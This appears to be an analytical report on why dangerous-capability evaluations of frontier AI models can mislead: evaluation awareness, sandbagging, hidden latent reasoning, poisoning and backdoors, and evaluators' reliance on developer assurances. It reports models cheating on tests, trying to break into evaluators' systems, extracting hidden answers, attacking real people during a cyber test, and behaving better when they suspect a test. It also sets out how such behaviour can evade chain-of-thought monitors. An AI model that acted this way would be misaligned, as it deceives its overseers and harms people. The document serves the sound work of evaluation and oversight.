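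Anthropic used a stricter measure in its system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts met this threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

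AISI and Anthropic used different tests and definitions, so their results don't show that Mythos 5.2 acts on its suspicions just under half the time.

### What awareness does to a capability score

Evaluation awareness undermines tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. According to the online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research thought for this reason that it could learn little about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a capability test, a genuine success shows that the model has the capability even if it knew about the test, so awareness makes only the failures harder to interpret.

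A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its low scores only slightly harder to interpret if almost every model has that suspicion. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that a sandbagging model would always suspect a test. If an honest model would suspect one 96% of the time, seeing the suspicion would raise the probability of sandbagging to 10.4%. If an honest model would suspect one only 5% of the time, seeing the suspicion would raise the probability to 69%.

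A model can't deliberately do worse only on tests if it doesn't recognize them, but evaluators of Mythos 5.2 can no longer rely on that argument for reassurance. The argument was never a complete defense, since a model could also hide a skill without recognizing tests, as Oak did by failing at one kind of task.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its score. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, describes the risk that a model will underperform to conceal a dangerous capability. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Opus 4.6 looked for the benchmark's answers online and tried to decrypt the test data, which could have raised its score. AISI saw a model try similarly hard to succeed at a cyber test that its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's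 evaluation systems.

Believing that a situation is a test can also remove a reason for restraint. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed, so its belief in the simulation can't be the whole explanation. Still, the model used its hacking skills even though it suspected a test.

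There is some direct evidence that telling a model about a test can change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It measured conduct, not ability, but a score can reflect both. If a grader had been accepting the cheated solutions, the extra line would have lowered Fable 5.2's score without any sandbagging.

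Developers and evaluators have so far reported little sign of models sandbagging unprompted. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of an AISI report by the law firm CMS, says that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

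How reassuring this is depends on whether monitoring would notice sandbagging. Cedar shows that a model can leave no trace of it in its transcripts, but Cedar had no plan to write down. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, has given a personal view that people can usually catch today's models when they deliberately do bad things, for example by reading the chain of thought. That is a reasonable basis for thinking that deliberate sandbagging is rare now.

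Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to detect hidden capabilities. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

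Evaluators could measure how awareness of being tested affects a capability score by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test and comparing the success rates. They would need roughly 1,600 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so a comparison of that size would cost about $32,000. Detecting a 20-point drop would take only about 90 runs in each condition.

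Removing all signs of a test is difficult. If a model treats 96% of tasks as possible tests anyway, removing a few clues may hardly change its behavior. Its success rates with and without those clues would then match, even if treating the tasks as tests lowered both. Tasks copied from real use would make a better comparison, but evaluators have few real cases to copy for the most dangerous abilities.

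## What if a model is built differently from what the tests assume?

Most tests for dangerous capabilities suit a single model with fixed weights that reasons in readable text. Developers have begun to build models differently, and each change undermines different tests. For example, if evaluators can't read a model's reasoning, they are less likely to find out why it failed.

### How a model can reason without writing

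Evaluators usually assume that a model has to write out its work on any problem that takes many steps. They depend on this assumption when they read a transcript to see whether the model was trying, and when they use a token limit to control how much thinking it does.

The assumption is reasonable for a standard language model. To produce one token, the model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which updates the hidden state, a long list of numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model has to output a token. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model can continue only by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back.

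A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers take in the text, four layers form the loop, and two more turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With r loops, the depth is:

layers per token = 2 + 4r + 2

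The model has eight layers, but with 32 loops its input passes through the equivalent of 132. Each loop receives the original input and the previous loop's result. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so people who run the model can choose how many to use. More loops improved its scores on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes greatly, and its math scores kept improving after its scores on easier questions had stopped rising.

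The number of loops is therefore one more setting that evaluators can get wrong. If they test such a model with 8 loops, it is 36 layers deep. An attacker who has the weights could run it with 64 loops, which makes it 260 layers deep. Both runs might use the same number of tokens, so evaluators could no longer tell from a token limit how much computation the model had done. Evaluators with black-box access might not be able to see or change the number of loops.

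Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, lets a model reason without words by feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input, without converting it to a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with looping, which adds depth without making the sequence longer. A looped model still outputs a token after its last loop, so a long chain of reasoning leaves some text in the transcript, while a model like Coconut can take many steps without leaving any.

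Hidden states can also hold much more information than text. The looped model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits of information. Its hidden state for one token contains 5,280 numbers, which take up about 84,000 bits at 16 bits each. No model uses all of that capacity, but the gap explains why a developer might want a model to reason in hidden states instead of text, which is often called "neuralese". *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the information lost in converting hidden states to text as a reason to expect this change. Its reasons against the change include the lower training efficiency of recurrent models and the business value of readable reasoning.

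### What OpenAI has said about Astra

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading companies, warned that the ability to read models' reasoning may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the paper asked developers to report changes of this kind.

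In September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. If he is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

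Evaluators can measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, whatever its design. They tell it to answer immediately, then estimate how long humans take on problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this for 14 models on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

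Astra is far above that trend at solving mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI estimates of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken about three years. The two studies used different problems, and AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of its problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

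It isn't clear how much of the jump came from Astra's architecture. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the loss of monitorability to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that both can contribute. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower perplexity (better text prediction after pretraining). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without written reasoning. Evaluators should therefore expect transcripts to become less informative even if developers never use recurrence again.

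OpenAI has already found that Astra's chains of thought reveal less than Sol's, mainly because they are shorter, and that most of the difference disappears when Astra reasons at length. When researchers told Astra to underperform deliberately and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its chain of thought usually failed to notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

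Two kinds of test could fill some of the gap, and the first measures the design itself. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to estimate a model's depth, meaning the longest chain of calculations it can perform without writing anything readable, and suggests that companies publish information about it. Counting only layers, a 100-layer model that took ten silent Coconut-style steps would have a depth of about 1,000. Depth is a measure of how much hidden reasoning the design allows, and the time horizon measures how much the model manages to do with it.

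The other approach is to inspect the hidden states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ramjee in which a probe detected bad reasoning in a backdoored Coconut-style model even when the model's output looked fine. Other researchers have partly translated hidden steps back into text, mostly for mathematics. These results are encouraging, but in the probe experiment, researchers had planted the backdoor themselves.

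### Abilities gained after the test

Tests that reset a model before every run miss whatever it would learn in use.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect with *Voyager*, an agent based on GPT-4 that played Minecraft. It saved each solution it worked out as a short program in a library, while GPT-4's weights stayed the same. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and it could use its library to solve new tasks in a new world. Without the library, its progress leveled off.

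Minecraft skills are harmless, but commercial agents can also run for long periods. In late September 2026, about four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix about dots to Astra's system card. It describes dots as "always-on agents" powered by Astra. If an agent like this keeps what it learns, a test that resets Astra before every run doesn't cover it.

If an agent keeps learning through its memory, evaluators can copy it, memory included, after weeks of use and give the copy the same tasks as in the first test. They would have to repeat this, because an agent that succeeded 1% of the time in January and doubled its success rate every month would succeed 64% of the time in July. Evaluators could also fill the memory with expert notes before the first test to see what the agent might eventually learn.

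A model could store what it learns in a recurrent state, a set of numbers it carries forward from one moment to the next, rather than in a library of notes that people can read. Redwood Research argues in its essay on elicitation that training might be unable to bring out long-run learning in such a model. Developers might train it on tasks that last for days and find that it can also learn over a month, because the skill generalizes, but still have no way to train month-long learning directly.

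Gradient descent would have to calculate how a change early in the month affects the result at the end. This is difficult because the calculation passes a signal backward through every step, and the signal can shrink or grow each time. If it shrinks by 10% per step, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps. If it grows by 10% per step, it becomes almost 14,000 times as large. Developers also often cut the calculation short for practical reasons. Geiping and colleagues sent the signal back through only the last eight loops of their model to save memory and computation.

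If a model of this kind deliberately failed a month-long test, evaluators might have no way to train it to stop failing. Nobody has shown this happening, and the leading models aren't yet built this way. Until someone finds a better test, the safest response is to limit how long the model can run before its memory is erased, and to test it for at least that long.

Hubinger thinks gradient hacking might be quite easy for a model that can write to a database or change its own weights. With a database, the model could keep a stable record of its goal and commitments and check itself against that record while training altered its weights. A model that could edit its weights might undo the training.

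This too is only an argument. Evaluators can reduce the risk by disconnecting the database and blocking changes to the weights while they fine-tune. They would then need to reconnect everything and test again, because people will use the model with its database.

### Routers, tools and teams

A test result is usually reported for one model, but a product may contain several. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned for longer. Someone testing the product could get answers from both without intending to.

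Suppose a product uses a router to send each task to either a fast model or a slower one. The slower model solves 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, the fast one solves 10%, and the router sends 80% of the tasks to the fast one. The product scores 20%, but a user who learned how to reach the slower model every time would succeed three times as often. There is no public case of a dangerous ability going unnoticed for this reason, and developers can avoid the problem by testing each model directly. Outside evaluators can do the same only if the developer lets them bypass the router.

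A model can also perform better in a product than it did in its own tests. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the safety report for o3 because the two shared an underlying model. This is sound if the o3 tests already allowed for everything o3-pro adds, but less so if they didn't, because keeping the best of several runs greatly raised scores on one of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks.

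Teams of agents can do better still. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) had one agent explore a website and plan the attack, while specialist agents tried particular types of attack. On a small set of real flaws that the agents knew nothing about, the team succeeded up to four times as often as earlier single-agent designs. The models were old and the set was small, but the result shows that a team can succeed where a single agent fails.

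The models in a team can come from different developers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful tasks into parts. A strong model that refuses harmful requests did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weak model without such safeguards did the rest. Together they completed tasks, such as writing code with deliberate security flaws, much more often than either did alone. A developer that tested only its own model would have missed this combined ability.

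Evaluators can't test every combination of models and tools. With 20 models and 10 optional tools, there are about 195,000 ways to combine two models with some set of tools. Evaluators can still test the complete product and look at where it fails. If a model can plan an attack but can't write the code for it, they can add a coding model that attackers could get, then rerun the test.

### What training data can predict

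Developers sometimes remove hazardous documents from the training data and argue that the finished model won't know what was in them. The evidence for this is fairly good. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Deeb and Roger, by contrast, recovered most of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed. If the training data was carefully filtered, then, failing a knowledge test is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

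Filtering dangerous documents out of a model's training data doesn't make the model safe if a user already has those documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Evaluators should repeat the test with relevant documents or a search tool available. A model that fails both with and without this help probably lacks the skill as well as the facts.

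Predictions from the data also assume that harmless-looking text teaches harmless things. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in the same way.

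The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs, whatever their content, can't move the student away from the teacher and generally moves it closer.

Most of the traits in these experiments were propensities, but one was an ability. A small network learned to recognize handwritten digits with more than 50% accuracy by copying its teacher's responses to random noise, even though the outputs it copied had nothing to do with digits. Abilities can therefore spread this way in principle, though nobody has shown it for anything as complicated as hacking. This matters because developers now train models partly on text from other models, and an auditor who reads that text may find nothing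 wrong with it. A record of which model wrote the text, and what that model could do, would be more useful to the auditor than the text itself.

A very small part of the training data can also affect how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Adding 250 of these documents was enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

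For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. If the documents were about the same length, an auditor who picked them at random would have to read roughly 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognize it. Automated searches can cover much more text, but the auditor still needs some idea of what to look for.

The experiment shows that an attacker's share of the training data is a poor measure of the attacker's influence. Gibberish is easy to produce and isn't a dangerous capability, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model a complex skill. It also doesn't show that the number stays the same for the far larger models now in use. Evaluators who want to rule out a hidden trigger need records of where the data came from, as well as tests on the finished model.

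### Training compute as a reason to test

Nobody can test every model thoroughly, so regulators need a way to choose which ones must be tested. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then evaluate it. This assumes that models below this threshold are probably too weak to need evaluation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and it correlates with capability. They don't think safeguards should be chosen based on compute alone.

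Some strong models fall below the European compute threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn it into R1, which performed about as well on reasoning tasks as one of OpenAI's best models at the time. There is no evidence that R1 was dangerous, but a rule based only on compute would have exempted a model close to the frontier. The Act lets the European Commission designate such models on other grounds.

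The rule of thumb also underestimates the number of operations used to train looped models, which use the same weights many times. For the model from Geiping and colleagues, which was trained on 800 billion tokens, it gives 1.7 × 10^22 operations. Each use of a weight takes about two operations, plus about four more if the training signal passes back through it. The model averages 32 loops in training and the signal passes back through the last eight, so the total is about 1.2 × 10^23, roughly seven times the simple estimate. A regulator would have to ask for the number of operations performed instead of calculating it from the model's size.

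Even an accurate total of training compute leaves out improvements made after training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that many cheap improvements of this kind raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, while its official total hardly changed. Looped models can also use more computation after release if people run more loops.

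A short set of capability tests would be a useful second filter. Redwood Research's tests of unwritten reasoning are cheap enough to run on many models, and evaluators could run a small sample of cyber and biology tasks in the same way. Any model that scored close to those already under scrutiny would get the full evaluation, regardless of its training compute.

### Which tests to replace

In the table, "observed" means someone has seen the usual assumption fail in an experiment or a released model, even if the result was harmless. "Argued" means the failure is so far only a prediction.

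| Design feature | Test or inference that depends on the usual design | Replacement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten reasoning | Reading transcripts to explain a low score | Measure performance without written reasoning, and probe hidden states | Observed in part; a leading model with fully hidden reasoning is only argued |
| Adjustable loops | Using a token limit to measure effort | Vary the loops and report total computation | Observed in a research model |
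| Saved notes or skills | Resetting the model before each run | Test copies with their accumulated memory, repeatedly | Observed in a game |
| Learning in a recurrent state | Fine-tuning to bring out full ability | None established; limit how long the model runs and test for that long | Argued |
| Access to a database or its own weights | Fine-tuning on matched examples | Block access during training, then restore it and test again | Argued |
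| Router | Testing the public product | Test every model behind the router | Argued |
| Tools and teams | Testing one model alone | Test the full system, and supply the parts it lacks | Observed |
| Filtered training data | Inferring inability from missing documents | Test with documents or a search tool | Observed |
| Training text from other models | Reading the text for warning signs | Trace which model wrote it, and test for that model's traits | Observed, mostly for propensities |
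| A few poisoned documents | Inspecting a random sample of the data | Check where the data came from, and search for triggers in the model | Observed in models of up to 13 billion weights |
| Low training compute | Deciding that a model needs no testing | Screen models with short capability tests | Observed |

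## Can evaluators check what a developer tells them about a model?

Many of these replacement tests need facts that only the developer has, such as how many loops a model runs or which model wrote its training text. To get these facts, outside evaluators usually rely on developer assurances, which are the developer's statements about a model's design or training. METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models are a well-documented example.

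### What OpenAI told METR

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It wanted to know whether this model, or OpenAI's models over the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster or survive without human help. METR concluded that both were unlikely, based partly on its own tests and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Those answers fall into five groups.

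| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training didn't encourage the model to hide information or mislead the evaluators | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and no training directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model isn't much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume |
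| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results, and has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight |
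| The assumptions behind METR's six-month forecast are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR wrote under the table, "We have not independently verified these statements, and assume they are true". Its conclusion therefore holds only if the statements are true. The first three groups matter most for a negative result, because they affect whether a low score means the model lacks the capability.

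Some of the assurances are also narrower than the assumptions they support. OpenAI ruled out direct pressure on the model's reasoning, but a model rewarded only for well-behaved answers might learn to make its reasoning look well-behaved too. The assurance about monitoring names GPT-5, the previous model, perhaps by mistake. OpenAI could also report only the evidence it knew about, so an honest developer could give all these assurances about a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed.

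### What METR checked for itself

METR estimated that Codex-Max has a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans that long. METR then looked for reasons the estimate might be much too low.

METR tried two other scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and a simple one with context compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and with Codex the time horizon fell below an hour. The comparison was rough because METR couldn't run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. These results are consistent with OpenAI's assurance about elicitation, but they can't show whether OpenAI had a better tool that it hadn't shared.

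METR read many failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something its agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon by about 28%. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of those, which METR counted as failures. The same monitor had detected 95% of known cheating by other models. The table shows how METR's choices affect the estimate.

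| How METR counted the runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks left out | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks left out | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The highest estimate is about twice the lowest, and its 95% interval reaches 17.4 hours. METR thought that even a time horizon of 20 hours would be too short for either of the dangers it was considering, so these choices had little effect on the conclusion.

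METR had much less evidence against sandbagging. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. But 30 of those came from scenarios about misconduct such as blackmail, and 20 from tests of strategies for subverting oversight. Only 31 came from RE-Bench's AI research tasks, and 11 of those were from an early, unfinished version of the model. Finding no sandbagging in the other 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 14% in such runs, even if the monitor never missed a case. The monitor had missed 21% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier trial.

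METR acknowledged that it had no great way to rule out sandbagging and might not find direct evidence if the model were doing it. It put more weight on the model's general unreliability and on how the scores matched other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations. In relying on those expectations, METR was partly using one of OpenAI's assurances to support another.

### From the first checklist to GPT-5.6 Sol

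METR's early work with developers was much more limited. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or the first Claude. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation or any formal expectation that the results would affect release.

The checklist first appeared in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarizes the answers in three groups, which are nearly the same as the first three for Codex-Max. One difference is that OpenAI said in August that no known technique or internal tool drastically improved performance. In November it said that it had shared any that did, so some may have existed.

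METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 and could read its reasoning in some of the tests. A monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but people reading the transcripts saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested. In one case it correctly identified the test. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could fake its results, but that doing so undetected would require an unlikely jump in ability. METR had asked OpenAI for background information partly to judge whether such a jump was likely.

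METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer, in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, that greater access and better methods had made this evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the checklist had made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. But readers of the evaluation can't judge the answers as METR did. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said it had redacted the checklist's specific wording, some further details about it, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that no redaction affected METR's conclusions.

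By June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was providing more access and information. METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version through an API and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR still couldn't get a reliable measurement, because it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

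| How METR treated Sol's cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure could understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids both errors but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by about 40% for Codex-Max and multiplied it by at least 24 for Sol.

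METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. So METR relied more on information from OpenAI where its own tests had worked least well. This judgment may have been the best available, but it isn't an independent check on what OpenAI said.

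### Is the released model the one evaluators tested?

Evaluators also need to know whether the developer releases the version they tested. METR received an early checkpoint of Codex-Max on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR reran them and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR learned that the checkpoint was final and that it might have a bug because OpenAI volunteered the information.

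Changing versions can also reduce the evidence about each one, because the runs are split between them. Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that would take a person more than 20 hours apiece. On each project, three of the attempts were by the early checkpoint and only two by the later one.

Evaluators can use statistics to check whether the public model is the same as the one they tested. They save the tested model's answers to a set of prompts, then send the same prompts to the public model. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, something has changed.

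Suppose evaluators ask both models to name heads or tails. The tested model picks heads 50% of the time and the released one 60%. With about 390 answers from each model, the evaluators have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 39,000 answers from each. Short answers take little compute to generate, and evaluators can combine the evidence from many prompts.

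A difference doesn't prove that the developer swapped the model. The public product might add its own instructions or use different randomness settings when choosing words, and either would change the answers without any change to the weights. The bug in Codex-Max might also have changed the answers in this way.

Finding no difference is also weak evidence that the models are identical. If further training improved only a model's hacking, its coin flips might stay the same, so evaluators should include prompts that require the dangerous skill. Even then, they could miss a change that appears only after a rare trigger. A dishonest developer might also recognize the prompts and send them to the old version. Evaluators can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and prompts that the developer hasn't seen.

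If evaluators have the weights, they can compute a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one weight does. Matching hashes show that two files are the same. Evaluators would still need evidence that the public service runs that file, such as a signed record from secure hardware.

### Could auditors verify the training and the safeguards?

OpenAI's assurance that nobody suppressed Codex-Max's capabilities is about the model's training, which METR couldn't observe through an API. An auditor inside the company could read the training code, see what the graders rewarded and interview several engineers separately. But a developer could leave something out of the records, so the auditor would also want to test whether the records are accurate.

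An evaluator can check a developer's account of training by repeating parts of it. Suppose the developer divides the run into 100 segments and saves the weights after each. The evaluator picks a segment, starts from the saved weights, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. If the developer misreported 30 segments, ten random checks have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer misreported only one, the chance is 10%, and raising it to 95% would mean repeating 95 segments, which would take almost as much computation as the original training.

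Repeating a training run may not produce exactly the same model, because computers can round numbers slightly differently each time. The auditor therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a developer could hide a small change among them. Even an accurate training record doesn't rule out sabotage. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer can plant a backdoor in some small networks through its choice of random numbers alone.

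Evaluators can test whether safeguards are off by making requests that the safeguards would normally block, but the results can mislead them because a safeguard doesn't always produce a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 never to give detailed, actionable help on topics such as biology that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It can give a safe, general answer instead, which an evaluator might mistake for a lack of knowledge. Separate programs also monitor what users ask and what the model writes. If OpenAI switched off only those programs, GPT-5 would still hold back details because the effects of that training are in its weights.

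Evaluators can check a developer's claim that a version of its model has no safeguards by comparing that version with the public one. If it gives much more detailed answers to dangerous questions and similar answers to harmless ones, the developer has probably removed at least some of the safeguards. If both versions answer dangerous questions vaguely, either the model doesn't know more or the safeguards are still on. Fine-tuning the model on a few detailed answers would help evaluators tell which, but they need the developer's permission.

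### Who decides what the public learns?

Evaluators who verify an assurance may still be unable to publish what they found. METR evaluated Codex-Max and Sol under nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both reports. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions at their request. But METR warned in the Sol report that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

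METR had already tried an arrangement that gave developers less control. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and other private information. The companies could redact their own private information but had no right to approve the public report. However, any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether another company took part and left. METR also admitted that it depends on good relationships with developers. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its assessment.

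Anthropic went further later in the year, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to get access similar to an employee's. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This time METR had the right to say so, and to say which of its findings depended on redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

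The deeper access led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, while Anthropic judged that they hadn't.

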